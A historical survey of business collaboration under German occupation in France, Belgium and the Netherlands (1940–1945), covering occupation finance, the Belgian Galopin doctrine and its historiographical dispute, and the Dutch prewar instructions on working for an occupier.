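# Economic collaboration by firms under German occupation, 1940–1945

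## What firms faced when Germany occupied Western Europe

Economic collaboration is business cooperation with an occupying power that is at least partly voluntary and goes beyond what the occupier forces on a firm. Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, and by the end of June the Netherlands, Belgium and France had all stopped fighting. The managers of their factories, mines and building firms had to decide whether to reopen and whom to work for. Most reopened, and a growing share of what they made went to Germany. *Collaboration in wartime France, 1940–1944* (Lemmes, 2008) puts German orders at a third of French industrial production just before the Allied landings of June 1944, and at half in the northern zone.

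Few of these managers admired Nazi Germany. Lemmes found that committed supporters were about as rare in French business as committed resisters, and that the great majority of firms fell somewhere in between. According to *Working for the New Order* (2006), Copenhagen Business School's notice of a book edited by the historian Joachim Lund, businesses across most of the continent accepted German contracts to survive, and the contracts also brought some companies stability.

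German aims shifted. After a first phase of looting, some Nazi planners wanted to turn France back into a farming country. Radtke-Delacor (2001), in *Produire pour le Reich*, dates systematic but still limited exploitation of French industry from the autumn of 1940. Because Germany had failed to defeat the Soviet Union quickly, Hitler turned to total economic mobilisation in 1942, and the demands on Western European firms rose.

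### Three occupation regimes

Unlike the other two countries, France kept its own government on its own soil. Under the armistice of 22 June 1940, German troops held three-fifths of the country, including Paris, the Atlantic coast and the main industrial regions. Marshal Philippe Pétain's government sat at Vichy, in the southern zone, which German troops did not occupy until November 1942. Vichy's laws applied in principle to the whole country, but in the occupied zone they needed the German military commander's approval. The German administration in Belgium governed two northern French departments, the Nord and the Pas-de-Calais.

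Pétain's ministers sought collaboration with Germany because they hoped to win France a favourable place in a German-ruled Europe. They encouraged firms to accept German orders as long as the state kept control of the dealings. Hitler never meant to treat France as a partner, and Vichy got little in return. But the policy mattered to hesitant managers because it gave them a legal framework and a patriotic justification for doing business with the enemy.

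The Belgian government fled, eventually to London, and left the ministries to their senior civil servants, the secretaries-general. A German military administration oversaw them, and Eggert Reeder ran its civil side. Reeder could not govern without Belgian intermediaries. According to Schram (2024), he regularly urged Berlin to avoid upheaval and to spare Belgian sensitivities, since the cooperation of local bodies made his administration more efficient. The secretaries-general followed a doctrine of the "lesser evil", which held that it was better for Belgians to run the country under German supervision than for Germans to run it directly.

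In the Netherlands the queen and cabinet also left for London, while the secretaries-general stayed at their desks. Hitler put a civilian over them, the Austrian Nazi Arthur Seyss-Inquart, as Reich Commissioner. *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*, a wartime collection of the occupied countries' laws by the Polish jurist Raphael Lemkin (1944), includes decrees of the Belgian and Dutch secretaries-general. A manager in Brussels or Rotterdam could thus receive German policy as an order from his own country's ministry. But his ministers were in London, on the side still at war, and not in the country to tell him that obeying was patriotic.

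### What the law allowed

*Hague Convention IV* (1907), the treaty on land warfare, set the international rules. Its annexed Regulations forbid pillage (Article 47) and the confiscation of private property (Article 46). Under Article 52, an occupier may requisition goods and services only for the needs of the army of occupation, in proportion to the country's resources, and without obliging inhabitants to take part in military operations against their own country. The occupier should pay in cash where possible, or else give a receipt and pay as soon as possible. Under Article 49, levies of money may serve only the army or the administration of the territory. But Article 53 lets the occupier seize munitions even from private owners, provided it returns them and pays compensation when peace is made.

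On this reading, the German army could requisition bread for its garrison in Lille, but not grain for its troops in Russia. The articles limit what an occupier may demand, but cover little of what a factory owner may agree to sell. A contract at a negotiated price looked like ordinary trade and let the Germans avoid most of the limits on requisition.

National criminal law applied to those who sold to the Germans. Article 115 of the Belgian Penal Code made supplying the enemy a crime punishable by death, and the French and Dutch codes also punished aid to an enemy in wartime. Managers who signed German contracts in 1940 therefore risked prosecution if Germany lost, although nobody could then foresee how postwar courts would weigh German pressure against free choice.

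### The Belgian memory of 1914–1918

Belgian industrialists had faced the same choice a generation earlier. Dirk Luyten's *Organization of War Economies (Belgium)* (1914-1918-online, 2022) describes their reluctance to produce directly for the German army while the Belgian army was still fighting. In October 1914, the textile federation refused to make anything that could serve German troops. The Germans responded in February 1915 with a decree that let them sequester a firm and run it for German purposes with its own capital. They also confiscated raw materials and gave them only to plants whose output they wanted.

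From 1917 the occupier turned to dismantling Belgian industry. A decree closed most of it, and only about 1,800 production sites were allowed to keep operating, out of some 260,000 prewar businesses. German contractors broke up plant for scrap or shipped it east. About 24,000 machines, valued for compensation at the price of scrap iron, went to Germany, and some were never used there.

The workers fared worse. Luyten's *Labour (Belgium)* (1914-1918-online, 2016) reports that half of the industrial workforce was wholly or partly unemployed by February 1915. In October 1916 the Germans began deporting men, both employed and unemployed, to work in Germany. They deported about 60,000, of whom between 1,250 and 1,316 died. Counts that include the army's zone behind the front reach about 120,000.

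It is unclear how far refusal caused all this. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a volume of congress papers on military history, supports the view that Belgian industry mostly refused to work for Germany, but it also points to requisitions and the loss of overseas suppliers and customers, which left many plants without raw materials. Those plants would have stood idle even if their owners had been willing to work for Germany. The refusal was also incomplete. The coal mines kept producing, partly for German use, and the exiled government agreed to this because Belgians needed the coal too. The Société Générale, the bank that controlled much of Belgian industry, made profits through nearly the whole war.

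Belgian business leaders in 1940 remembered a simpler story, in which firms had refused to work for the Germans and had lost first their machines and then their men. They also had a new reason for caution. An international relief committee had fed Belgium during the First World War, but no such aid was in prospect in 1940. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* lists Belgium's dependence on Germany for imported food and the fear of new deportations among the reasons Belgian industrialists gave for going back to work. Northern France had been through a similar occupation, but the Netherlands had been neutral in the first war and had no such experience.

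### The occupier's levers over a firm

The Germans brought back much the same instruments in 1940. Lemmes lists those used in France, the most general of which was control over the distribution of raw materials. Without steel or coal, a metalworks could not supply even French customers, and a German order often came with an allocation of scarce materials. Domestic demand had shrunk and export markets had gone, so Germany was the only buyer left for many products.

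Firms also faced the threat of losing their plant. Large-scale pillage lasted only for the first weeks, but the Germans never gave up confiscation entirely, and came to use it mainly as a warning to firms that hesitated. The builder Campenon Bernard had been extending the port of Brest since 1935 when the German navy took over the site. Under threat of requisition, the company continued the work for the German navy. Officials of the French navy ministry approved, preferring that a French firm do the work and save its equipment and staff.

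The Germans could also take a firm's workers. This threat grew much greater from 1942, when Germany began to draft French civilians on a large scale. The draft also led many young Frenchmen to seek jobs on German building sites in France, because those jobs protected them from being sent to Germany. The Germans could fine a firm or close it. Arresting an owner or manager was among the more extreme measures, and deportation to a prison or camp in Germany was extremely rare.

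These levers had limits, because Germany wanted to hold France with as few personnel as possible and force alone could not have produced complicated goods on time. The occupier needed engineers and managers who were willing to negotiate. In the construction industry, which Lemmes studied most closely, French firms that turned down an offer from a German company were not punished, and none had to work inside Germany. Two large public works companies, Fougerolle and Hersent, survived the war without significant German orders, though their activity shrank heavily. This evidence comes from one industry and large firms whose skills the Germans valued; a small workshop with one customer and no stocks was in a weaker position.

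### How the occupied country paid

German buyers usually paid well. *The financial and monetary aspect of the spoliation of artworks during the Occupation*, a study from the French national institute of art history (INHA), distinguishes three channels through which they got the money.

German troops arrived with special notes in marks, the *Reichskreditkassenscheine*, which they could spend in the occupied countries but not in Germany. French shopkeepers had to accept them, and the Banque de France had to exchange them for francs and charge the cost to the French government. The Germans fixed the rate at 20 francs to the mark. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) cites the historian Alan Milward's estimate that this overvalued the mark by 50 percent, based on the dollar rates of June 1940.

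Occupation costs were the largest channel. The armistice obliged France to pay for the upkeep of the occupying troops, and a German note of 8 August 1940 set the bill at 20 million marks, or 400 million francs, a day. France had to pay ten days in advance, with charges backdated to 25 June, into an account at the Banque de France from which the German military administration could draw freely. The sum was not based on what the troops cost, and at first the Germans could not spend it all. They lowered the rate to 300 million francs a day in May 1941, then raised it to 500 million in December 1942. Vichy paid with advances from the Banque de France, then tried to take the new money out of circulation by selling bonds to savers. Occhino and colleagues estimate that taxes, borrowing and new money each covered roughly a third of the state's spending under the occupation.

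Germany and the occupied countries settled their trade through clearing. Germany had moved its trade agreements to this system in the 1930s because it was short of foreign currency (Schirmann 2022, *Vers l'organisation d'une économie de guerre*). Under clearing, no money crosses the border. Importers in each country pay their own clearing office, which uses the receipts to pay that country's exporters. The accounts balance if imports and exports are equal in value. Under the Franco-German agreement of 14 November 1940, Germany bought heavily from France and restricted what it sold in return, so France had to finance the gap. Early in 1941, Belgium and the Netherlands entered clearing arrangements run through Berlin.

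Suppose, for example, that a French engineering firm sells machine tools to a company in Stuttgart for 2,000,000 francs, or 100,000 marks at 20 francs to the mark. The German buyer pays the marks into the clearing office in Berlin. The French office owes the firm 2,000,000 francs but has only 500,000 from French importers of German goods to set against the sale, so the French Treasury advances the other 1,500,000. The German buyer has its machine tools, the firm has its full price, and France holds a claim on Berlin for 75,000 marks that it has almost no means of spending. By the end of 1943, such claims on Germany came to 118.8 billion francs.

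If the German army in Paris placed the same order, it would pay the firm 2,000,000 francs from the occupation account, about seven minutes' worth of the daily levy of 1940. No German would have paid anything, and France would not even receive a claim in return. The exchange rate would not affect the price here, but it did in the Stuttgart case. If the mark was overvalued by 50 percent, a fair rate would have been about 13.3 francs to the mark, and the German company would have had to pay 150,000 marks for the same machines.

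A firm's books showed none of this, because a German order looked like any other sale and often a better one. Lemkin wrote of an atmosphere of false business prosperity in some occupied countries. The French finance inspector Arnoult, whom Occhino and colleagues quote, later said that the Germans had always paid properly, but "with the money that they stole from us". Taxpayers, savers and consumers bore the cost, while the supplier made his usual margin. A manager who looked only at his own accounts therefore had good reason to accept.

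### What counts as collaboration

Historians disagree about the word "collaboration", and some would drop it because it implies a moral judgment. Lemmes uses it for cooperation that a firm chose at least in part. The firm must have had other options, and its cooperation must have gone beyond what it needed to survive and beyond waiting to see who won. He reserves "collaborationism" for cooperation motivated by political agreement with Nazi Germany.

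French historians commonly divide firms into those that collaborated out of conviction, those that did so willingly for profit, and those that did so to survive. Conviction is the easiest motive to recognise, though even firms that had it could have other motives. The standard French example of such a firm is the builder Sainrapt et Brice. Its head, Louis-Pierre Brice, had long admired German technology, patented a process in Germany and taken on building projects there. Yet the firm seems to have begun working for the German navy at least partly under threat of requisition, and German work made up 40 percent of its turnover in 1940–1944, a modest share for a construction firm.

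Profit and survival are much harder to distinguish. A company that makes no profit will not survive for long, so the same contract can serve both ends. Some firms were clearly after profit, such as those founded along the Atlantic coast, without machines or know-how, just to hire workers and rent them out to the Organisation Todt, the German agency for military building. But an established builder that replaced its lost French customers with German ones might have been trying to survive, or expanding at its competitors' expense, or doing the first in 1941 and the second by 1943. Keeping its machines out of German hands averted an immediate danger and also left it well placed for postwar reconstruction.

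The definition also has a problem with the third type. By Lemmes's own terms, a firm that did only the minimum needed to survive did not collaborate, so this type falls outside the category. The historian François Marcot has proposed calling such conduct "forced adaptation" instead. Lemmes replies that the new name still requires someone to define the minimum, which varied by trade, region and year. Construction firms, for example, could find French work until 1942, especially in the south. Once German pressure had closed most French building sites, a German contract might be the only way to keep operating at a reasonable level, so a firm that signed one in 1943 had fewer alternatives than one that had done so in 1941.

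## The Galopin doctrine in Belgium, 1940–1944

On 15 May 1940, the day before the Belgian government left Brussels, foreign minister Paul-Henri Spaak and finance minister Camille Gutt called in three bankers: Alexandre Galopin of the Société Générale, Max-Léo Gérard of the Banque de Bruxelles and Fernand Collin of the Kredietbank. The ministers asked the bankers to keep paying state employees' salaries. Everyone present later agreed on this, but they disagreed about whether the ministers had also asked the bankers to keep industry running. The question mattered after the liberation because supplying the enemy was a crime, and a government mandate would have been a strong defence.

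Etienne Verhoeyen (1978), in *Enkele beschouwingen rond de houding van de Belgische industrielen*, compares the conflicting accounts of the meeting, for which no minutes have been found. Collin remembered Spaak saying he was entrusting Belgium to the bankers, while Spaak told parliament in 1946 that the ministers had merely expressed their confidence. According to a note by Gérard dated 30 June 1940, the three men were to vouch for whatever work seemed indispensable under the occupation. But the note became public only after the war, and Verhoeyen accepts its date with some caution. In October 1944 the bankers reported to Spaak and Gutt that the ministers had charged them with keeping the country at work as far as they thought necessary. The government answered in November that nobody had raised the subject.

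A military court sided with the bankers when it reduced the sentences of a group of tailors from Binche, because it thought the tailors had relied in good faith on government guidelines. Spaak replied that no government would have let a few private individuals decide how to interpret Article 115 of the penal code. His answer was weak, since the bankers claimed only to have received general guidelines. Verhoeyen notes that each side had every reason to prefer its own version, but he leans towards the bankers' version.

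The three bankers formed the core of the Galopin Committee, an informal group that met irregularly and included every major industrial and financial interest in Belgium. John Gillingham points out in *The Baron de Launoit* (1974) that the committee had no legal power to enforce its decisions and depended on the economic weight of its members. Galopin, whom German officials called the uncrowned king of Belgium, headed the country's largest holding company. He also chaired the steelmaker Cockerill and, according to the encyclopedia article *Alexandre Galopin*, the arms manufacturer Fabrique Nationale.

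### The note of July 1940

Galopin set out the committee's policy on 15 July 1940 in a note entitled "Should we resume industrial production in Belgium, and to what extent?" His main argument was about food. The British blockade had cut off overseas supplies, so Belgium could import food only with German consent. The committee set a target of 6 billion francs a year in exports to Germany, the amount it thought Belgium needed to pay for imported food. This was ambitious, because Germany had taken only 12 percent of Belgian exports before the war, and all exports had stopped in June 1940.

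Keeping people at work in Belgium was also meant to prevent a repeat of the deportations of 1916. Another aim was to keep industry competitive, because the shutdown during the First World War had left Belgian factories with outdated equipment and behind their foreign competitors. Verhoeyen considers this one of the doctrine's real motives from the beginning, although he finds that Galopin used it as a justification mainly from 1941.

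The note also limited what industry should produce. Galopin wrote that all manufactured goods served the war directly or indirectly, so industry should make only those least directly useful to the armies, and only as much as the population needed to survive. Otherwise, "the very justification for resuming work would disappear" (his emphasis).

According to Gillingham's summary, Article 115 made it illegal for a supplier to sell weapons to the enemy or to do any business with the enemy in order to enrich himself. The committee therefore ruled out arms and munitions, and told firms not to enter new product lines or expand their plants. A firm that kept to its usual goods and its usual size could more easily deny that it had sought to get rich from the occupation.

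Galopin knew that drawing the line at weapons was partly arbitrary. Patrick Nefors reports in *Civilians and occupation* (in *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*) that Galopin openly admitted that crude steel could be worth as much to the enemy as shells. But he had to stop somewhere, and he argued that making weapons would offend the workers' sense of honour. The Germans put Fabrique Nationale under their own administrator. Other firms systematically delayed semi-military orders and tried to work as much as possible for Belgian customers.

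### One line for every firm

Galopin wanted the firms in each industry to share German orders in proportion to their size. He argued in the July note that this suited the occupier's plans for organising Belgian industry and would avoid the disputes about managers' patriotism that were bound to arise if firms acted on their own.

The second reason was to protect firms from prosecution after the war. If every steelmaker supplied Germany, none could later claim to have refused, and a prosecutor would have to charge the whole industry or explain why he had singled out one firm. Verhoeyen concludes that the committee made sure all companies were in roughly the same position. The precaution seems to have worked. Luyten, who studied the postwar prosecutions, found that the courts mainly punished employers who had broken with their industry's common line, started new activities or grown strongly.

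Some managers let the Germans seize their firms, or even pressed for a German administrator, so that they could go on supplying Germany, including with arms, without being held responsible.

The committee could not order firms to obey, but German methods of economic control gave it a way to pressure them. On 12 June 1940 the Comité Central Industriel, the main employers' federation, unanimously agreed to organise Belgian industry on the German model. Each branch received a commodities office to distribute raw materials, while existing cartels largely continued to decide who produced what. Galopin urged steelmakers to join a new compulsory syndicate, Sybelac. He expected the Germans to let Belgian producers run their own affairs in return for "loyal collaboration", by which he meant loyal within the limits of their duties as Belgians. As Gillingham notes, the offices also let established firms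 deny materials to a reluctant or overambitious competitor.

### The revisions of 1941 and 1942

The food argument failed within a year. Gillingham probably goes too far in maintaining that Belgians grew practically everything they ate during the occupation and that agricultural imports fell from negligible to almost nothing. Mark Van den Wijngaert, in his chapter of *België in de Tweede Wereldoorlog. Deel 9* (Verhoeyen, Meyers and colleagues, 1990), writes that Belgium still depended on imported bread grain, and that the secretary-general for agriculture obtained enough from Germany to bridge the gap between harvests. But he agrees that German supplies fell far short of what Belgian industry delivered. Official rations dropped to about 1,300 calories a day, and many hungry workers went on strike in the first half of 1941.

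On 1 April 1941 Galopin invited about twenty lawyers, industrialists, economists and bankers to the Société Générale to reconsider the policy. Collaborationist newspapers reported that the guests had discussed stopping work for Germany. When the alarmed military administration questioned Galopin, he said he had persuaded them to continue.

Galopin's second note, of 30 June 1941, went much further than the first. He wanted to raise industrial production from 60 to 80 percent of its prewar level, and recommended accepting every German order except those for arms and munitions in the strict sense. According to Gillingham, the note in effect doubled the export target of 1940. Galopin now argued that production would keep more Belgians from leaving to work in Germany and, above all, would defend Belgium's competitive position. Work increased even though it was no longer justified by the test he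 had set himself a year earlier.

Galopin also wrote in the second note that Belgian industrialists would have to explain themselves if England won, but not if Germany did. He called the German economic system the best to have appeared in recent years, provided that Belgians stayed in control.

The banks took on little of the risk. The large banks and holding companies had founded the Emissiebank in July 1940, and under the clearing system it paid Belgian suppliers in advance for what they sold to Germany. Verhoeyen describes in *De Emissiebank* how the bank's leaders got the secretary-general for finance to guarantee these advances with public money. The guarantee was limited to 1 billion francs in August 1940, rose to 1.5 billion in November and became unlimited a year later. At the liberation Germany owed about 62 billion francs. The banks had lost nothing, and suppliers kept their payments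 even though a postwar commission of inquiry found that they were not entitled to the money.

By the autumn of 1941 the bankers' own lawyers were uneasy. The jurist René Marcq warned in September that if the Emissiebank let the German debt grow without serious resistance, it could be accused of financing the enemy. It would then have to plead coercion or a "state of necessity", meaning that it had broken the law to prevent something worse. Galopin had already used the necessity argument in his June note, and from 1942 it became one of the main arguments for the doctrine.

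The state of necessity was hardest to invoke for payments whose purpose the Germans refused to disclose. The Emissiebank rightly suspected that this money went to collaborationist movements and to black-market purchases, especially of war material. In May 1942 the military administration promised to keep these disguised payments below 50 million francs a month, but they averaged 467 million a month over the rest of the year. François Cracco, who ran the National Bank's foreign department, wrote in July that private enterprise had never done so much to endanger the interests of the community. Galopin insisted that small and medium-sized firms were mostly to blame, but a new inquiry he had requested found that the whole of industry was involved.

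In October the directors of the National Bank proposed withdrawing from the clearing system, but the industrialists and bankers preferred to keep negotiating. On 1 November the Germans demanded 750 million francs by ten o'clock the next morning, and threatened to take the directors, administrators and some of the staff hostage if anyone sabotaged the banks' equipment. The bank paid. The Germans coerced this payment, but for more than two years before it the bankers had accepted the arrangement and protested only against particular payments.

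In October 1942 the Germans introduced compulsory labour service in Germany, and about 200,000 Belgians had to go. In Nefors's view, this destroyed Galopin's argument about deportation but also gave him a stronger one, because the Germans now openly used the threat of deportation to blackmail industry. Hermann Röchling, the German in charge of Belgian iron and steel, used this threat to increase production until the end of 1943.

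Gillingham doubts that working for Germany protected anyone before the end of 1943. German negotiators always answered that they had no authority to grant exemptions from deportation in return for accepting orders, because different offices handled production and labour. Deliveries and deportations also rose together until the end of that year. This shows that production did not prevent deportation, but not how many more workers the Germans would have taken if the factories had been idle.

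### London and the death of Galopin

Spaak told parliament in 1946 that the committee had never approached the government in London. A few months later, Belgian newspapers published letters that Gutt had sent through Lisbon in February 1941 to Félicien Cattier, a close associate of Galopin. Gutt had set out a view nearly identical to Galopin's before he received Galopin's first note. He argued that people had to eat, so Belgium had to buy food abroad and sell goods to pay for it. In May he wrote to another industrialist that one would like to produce only goods that were not for war, but this was impossible because "everything is war". He added that what mattered was how one went about it and dealt with the Germans, and that he trusted his friends completely on this.

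Relations worsened later that year, mainly because of a quarrel over the National Bank, according to Verhoeyen. The London government was suing in the United States to recover Belgian gold that the French had handed over to Germany, and its case required that the bank's legal seat be in London. In January 1942 Gutt telegraphed Galopin that the governor in Brussels, Albert Goffin, should resign. Galopin did not pass this on to Goffin or anyone else concerned. A secret contact group also brought him instructions from London on economic collaboration, which he apparently kept from his colleagues as a precaution. In April 1942 Gutt sent another banker a message that Germany was already beaten, a clear warning to men who had counted on a negotiated peace.

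Assassins killed Galopin at his home in the Brussels suburb of Etterbeek on 28 February 1944. Belgian radio in London paid him no tribute. The German military administration praised his services at length, including his success in overcoming Belgian businessmen's growing reluctance, and called his death a loss to the German war economy. Verhoeyen suspects that this account is exaggerated too, since Galopin had been under pressure from both sides.

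### Where firms followed the doctrine

The doctrine had the most influence where the holding companies were strongest. Luyten compared coal, metals, textiles and construction, and found that it guided the heavy industries, which tried to avoid clearly military orders. Much of their output still went to Germany. According to figures reproduced by Gillingham, fifteen steelworks sent just over a fifth of their shipments directly to Germany between June 1940 and September 1944. A slightly larger share went into goods that other Belgian firms made for German buyers, bringing the total for German orders to about 44 percent. In Belgian steel manufacturing, the German share by value rose from about a third in 1941 to 67 percent in 1942.

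The share was lower for coal. About 20 percent of output left the country, according to Nefors, some of it for France and Luxembourg. Belgium had been a net importer of coal, so these exports, together with the lack of iron ore from Alsace-Lorraine, limited how much steel its mills could make. Low steel production is poor evidence of resistance because, as Nefors argues, such shortages determined output as much as any change in the attitude of Belgian businessmen.

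Textile and construction firms did not follow the doctrine and were generally more willing to work for Germany. Many textile businesses were small, and in Flanders their owners often sympathised with the German New Order. A Nazi collaborator headed the textile office. Flemish nationalists, including some members of the collaborationist party VNV, used the new bodies to challenge the French-speaking elite that dominated the Belgian economy. Firms also had practical reasons to accept German orders. Raw materials were especially scarce in textiles, and small mills had no holding company to support them if they refused.

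The new offices regulated production closely, but Luyten found that labour relations were in practice deregulated, so employers could hold down wages and pass some of the costs of the production policy on to workers. The Comité Central Industriel had planned a general wage cut soon after the surrender in 1940. Catholic employers objected that it was reactionary and would bring only a short-term gain. Many industrialists also welcomed the disappearance of free trade unions that year, and Verhoeyen thinks the state's guarantee of social peace attracted them more than anything else in the German system.

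### Baron de Launoit

Baron Paul de Launoit controlled Belgium's second-largest financial and industrial group, which included the Banque de Bruxelles and Ougrée-Marihaye, the largest Belgian steel producer. In the summer of 1940 he looked like the partner the Germans wanted. He spoke warmly of a coal and steel area from the Ruhr to northern France, and the Dresdner Bank's representative in Brussels praised his "remarkable civil courage" in appearing in public with Germans. The same banker found the Société Générale's attitude negative.

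That summer Ougrée signed an agreement with Otto Wolff, a steel trading firm in Cologne. Wolff would sell the steel of Ougrée and several associated firms in Germany and German-controlled Europe, and Ougrée would sell German steel in Belgium. The full agreement was to begin after a peace treaty, but some of its terms applied at once. With overseas export markets closed, the agreement might have given de Launoit control of the Belgian steel industry. Almost nothing came of it, because the Germans soon sent their orders through Sybelac, where a private trader had no say. News of the agreement leaked at the end of 1940, and the underground press and Allied propaganda made Ougrée notorious.

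De Launoit became more careful than Galopin. In June 1941 he refused an order for 940 tonnes of steel billets that could be made into 75 mm shells. Cockerill had received a similar order, and de Launoit told Galopin that Cockerill could explain accepting such work, but that at Ougrée it would feed the campaign against the company. Galopin answered that firms should refuse no work compatible with national dignity, and that supplying a raw material was not the same as supplying arms, but he conceded in the same letter that in a total war every delivery helped the enemy. Verhoeyen reports that Galopin decided to follow Ougrée's example, and suspects that he did not want his competitor to look more patriotic after the war.

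At de Launoit's request, the German military governor cancelled the order for shells, but a disguised order soon replaced it and the shells were still made. Ougrée now shipped the billets to a firm at Eschweiler, just across the border, which sent them back to German-run workshops on the Cockerill site for finishing. The order was renewed twice. De Launoit's group also had resisters among its leaders. Henri Story, a director of one of its holding companies, worked for an intelligence network and died in the Gross-Rosen concentration camp.

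How much Ougrée produced for Germany depends on what is counted. Every order for steel in occupied Belgium carried a certificate that followed the metal through to the finished product, and postwar court experts used these certificates to find that 41 percent of the firm's output had served German interests. Their final judgment, however, counted only goods that were billed to German customers and had a suspect or military destination, which came to 3.5 percent. Boiler plate sold to a Belgian company building tank wagons for Germany, for example, was included in the first figure but not the second. Gillingham regards even 41 percent as a minimum, since it leaves out steel for the mines, railways and power stations on which German orders also depended. That share is close to the 44 percent for the fifteen steelworks together, so de Launoit's early enthusiasm for Germany made little difference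 to what his mills delivered.

### The historians' dispute

Fernand Baudhuin, an economist who had advised the Société Générale and attended the meeting of April 1941, published the first account, a history of the wartime economy, in 1945. He argued that industry had produced to pay for food and prevent deportations, and blamed any production beyond that on German coercion or on a few profiteers who ignored the committee's limits.

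Gillingham attacked each of these points in 1974 and again in a 1977 book. Besides his evidence on food and labour, he used the de Launoit case to show that the large deliveries came from firms that followed the committee's line. He also thought the Germans were too weak to have forced firms to deliver. The military administration never had more than a thousand officials, yet deliveries from Belgium rose from 1.07 billion marks in 1941 to 1.26 billion in 1943, even as a German victory became less likely. He concluded that if the policy had spared Belgium a harsher regime like the one in the Netherlands, this was because industry had collaborated efficiently. Yet he also wrote that once firms had decided in 1940 to stay in business, they had little choice but to produce what the Germans wanted.

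Baudhuin replied in the same journal. Collin, by then the last survivor of the committee, published a defence of its policy in 1977. Verhoeyen thought Gillingham had drawn hasty conclusions from too little evidence. He proposed instead that the industrialists had collaborated efficiently on some levels and resisted efficiently on others, mainly to keep the economy in Belgian hands. In a longer study published in 1986, he called their conduct a policy of the "lesser evil".

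Van den Wijngaert was more sympathetic to Galopin. In his 1990 book he preferred the term "accommodation" to "collaboration". He had access to Galopin's papers at the Société Générale, but Luyten points out that he relied mainly on documents attached to a 1946 memorandum, which the committee's heirs had written to defend themselves to the chief military prosecutor. Nefors reconstructed production figures from Belgian and German archives for his 2000 book, and put "collaboration" in quotation marks in its title. He stresses that the committee could only react to German policy. His account of Röchling's blackmail also weakens Gillingham's argument about coercion, because it shows that pressure on the steel industry grew in the second half of the war.

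The terms "lesser evil" and "accommodation" were meant to avoid a simple choice between collaboration and resistance. But they still define employers by their response to the Germans, and can obscure what employers wanted for themselves. Luyten's findings on wages and on the rivalry between Flemish and French-speaking businessmen concern such aims, which predated the invasion.

Léon Bekaert, a West Flemish wire manufacturer, for example, kept such aims even after he changed sides. Throughout the occupation he sat on the Galopin Committee and headed the official organisation for metalworking. In 1940 he was the king's choice to lead a planned economic council, and he approached Verdinaso, an authoritarian movement which he expected to gain a share of power. By early 1942 he had joined the secret group that represented the London government in Belgium, and after the war he became president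 of the national employers' federation.

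## Dutch firms, the 1937 instructions and German contracts

The Dutch had no equivalent of the Galopin Committee, but their government had ruled on work for an enemy before the invasion. In May 1937 the cabinet of Hendrikus Colijn drew up the *Aanwijzingen*, instructions on how civil authorities should behave under an occupier. According to *Koninkrijk deel 02 Neutraal*, a volume of Loe de Jong's history of the Netherlands in the Second World War, the government sent them as a secret document in 1938 to the provinces, which passed them on to the mayors. No version went to private firms.

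### What the instructions allowed

In *Koninkrijk deel 04 eerste helft*, De Jong quotes the 1937 instructions' passage on labour, which interprets the Hague rule against forcing inhabitants into military operations against their own country. Forbidden work included digging trenches, building fortifications, transporting troops or munitions, and making munitions, military clothing and equipment. Repairs to roads, bridges and buildings were allowed because they served the population, even if the enemy also benefited. But such work was forbidden if the enemy wanted it almost solely for military purposes, as with a strategic railway of no use to civilians. The passage was stricter than Galopin's ban on arms and munitions because it also covered uniforms.

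The Germans soon found a counter-argument. The best-known handbook of international law at the time, by Lassa Oppenheim and Hersch Lauterpacht, had a footnote on the so far unsuccessful attempts to extend the ban from military operations to "military preparations and the like". The Germans concluded that work on such preparations was lawful. After the war a Dutch professor told Lauterpacht how much trouble the footnote had caused. Lauterpacht apologised for the "ill-considered" passage, which he had taken over from Oppenheim.

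Few of the people who had to decide in May 1940 had read the instructions. None of the ministers who took office in August 1939 had belonged to the cabinet that wrote them, and the minister of justice, Pieter Gerbrandy, later admitted with shame that he had not known of them. Another minister recalled in 1968 that the cabinet had mentioned them a few times, but De Jong could not confirm this. According to Houwink ten Cate's *Generaal Winkelman, secretaris-generaal Hirschfeld en de Duitse bezettingspolitiek in mei-juni 1940* (1990), many municipal officials did know them. Hans Max Hirschfeld, the senior civil servant for trade and industry, had never heard of them before the invasion. The German military administration had a translation on the day the Dutch army capitulated.

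Neither the government nor the armed forces had told companies with defence contracts what to do if war came. Article 102 of the penal code made it a crime to aid the enemy, but no enemy had occupied the country since 1813, and nobody knew how the article applied to factories.

A firm's response therefore depended largely on whom it asked. In Maastricht the Germans wanted a wooden bridge over the Meuse so that they could move their own military bridge to Belgium. The local authorities refused, citing the Hague Regulations. Dutch contractors followed their example, so a German contractor had to build the bridge. In the Eindhoven district, the vehicle maker Van Doorne also refused at first when a German officer demanded on 13 May that it repair about ten army vehicles. The brothers who ran the firm turned to the mayor. The next day the chairman of the chamber of commerce, who evidently did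 not know the instructions, called the main factories together and passed on a German demand that everyone resume work. At the meeting the brothers also heard that in 1914 the Germans had shot Belgian managers who refused to work and had reopened their factories under new managers. All the factories in the district went back to work, Van Doorne's after some delay.

### General Winkelman's orders

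On 13 May, while the cabinet waited for a ship to England, two ministers handed government authority to the commander-in-chief, General Henri Winkelman. At first he gave firms little reason to hesitate. The surrender terms required private businesses to keep working at full capacity, and he urged the population to return to work. On 18 May he stopped weapons production for the Dutch forces and told industry to continue all other production. Houwink ten Cate found that the idea of stopping weapons production came from the German commander, Fedor von Bock, who saw no need to equip a defeated army.

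This left fewer than a hundred large defence suppliers without their main customer. They employed about 125,000 people, a tenth of the industrial workforce, and some shipyards had been fully booked until 1944. German naval officers reached the largest yards within two hours of the order appearing in the morning papers. Dutch naval officers soon signed over contracts for unfinished ships to the German navy, so the Dutch state no longer had to pay the remaining instalments. Hirschfeld helped to transfer an order for 800,000 metres of uniform cloth to the German army. The instructions, which he had never seen, forbade making military clothing.

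On 19 May shipyard directors asked Winkelman whether they could build warships for Germany. No reliable record of his answer exists. De Jong believes Winkelman more or less told them that the work was forbidden but they could not refuse if the Germans used force. Houwink ten Cate believes he let them go ahead on normal commercial terms. Wilton-Fijenoord, the largest yard, resumed its naval work.

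Winkelman was much firmer when he met the industrialists again on 23 May. He said he would not blame a worker who obeyed a German holding a pistol to his chest, but "accepting an order for work is not force majeure". When the industrialists asked what would happen if the Germans deported their workers, he answered that this was quite possible, but he still could not accept Dutchmen making weapons that might be used against other Dutchmen.

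He put the ban in writing on 27 May. It covered weapons, ammunition, military vehicles and anything that could serve only for military operations. His legal adviser, Captain J.D. Schepers, had suggested the word "only". Schepers soon relied on it to arrange for the airline KLM and the aircraft maker Fokker to repair engines from German transport planes that had been shot down, arguing that nobody could tell from an engine whether it belonged in a fighter or a Red Cross plane.

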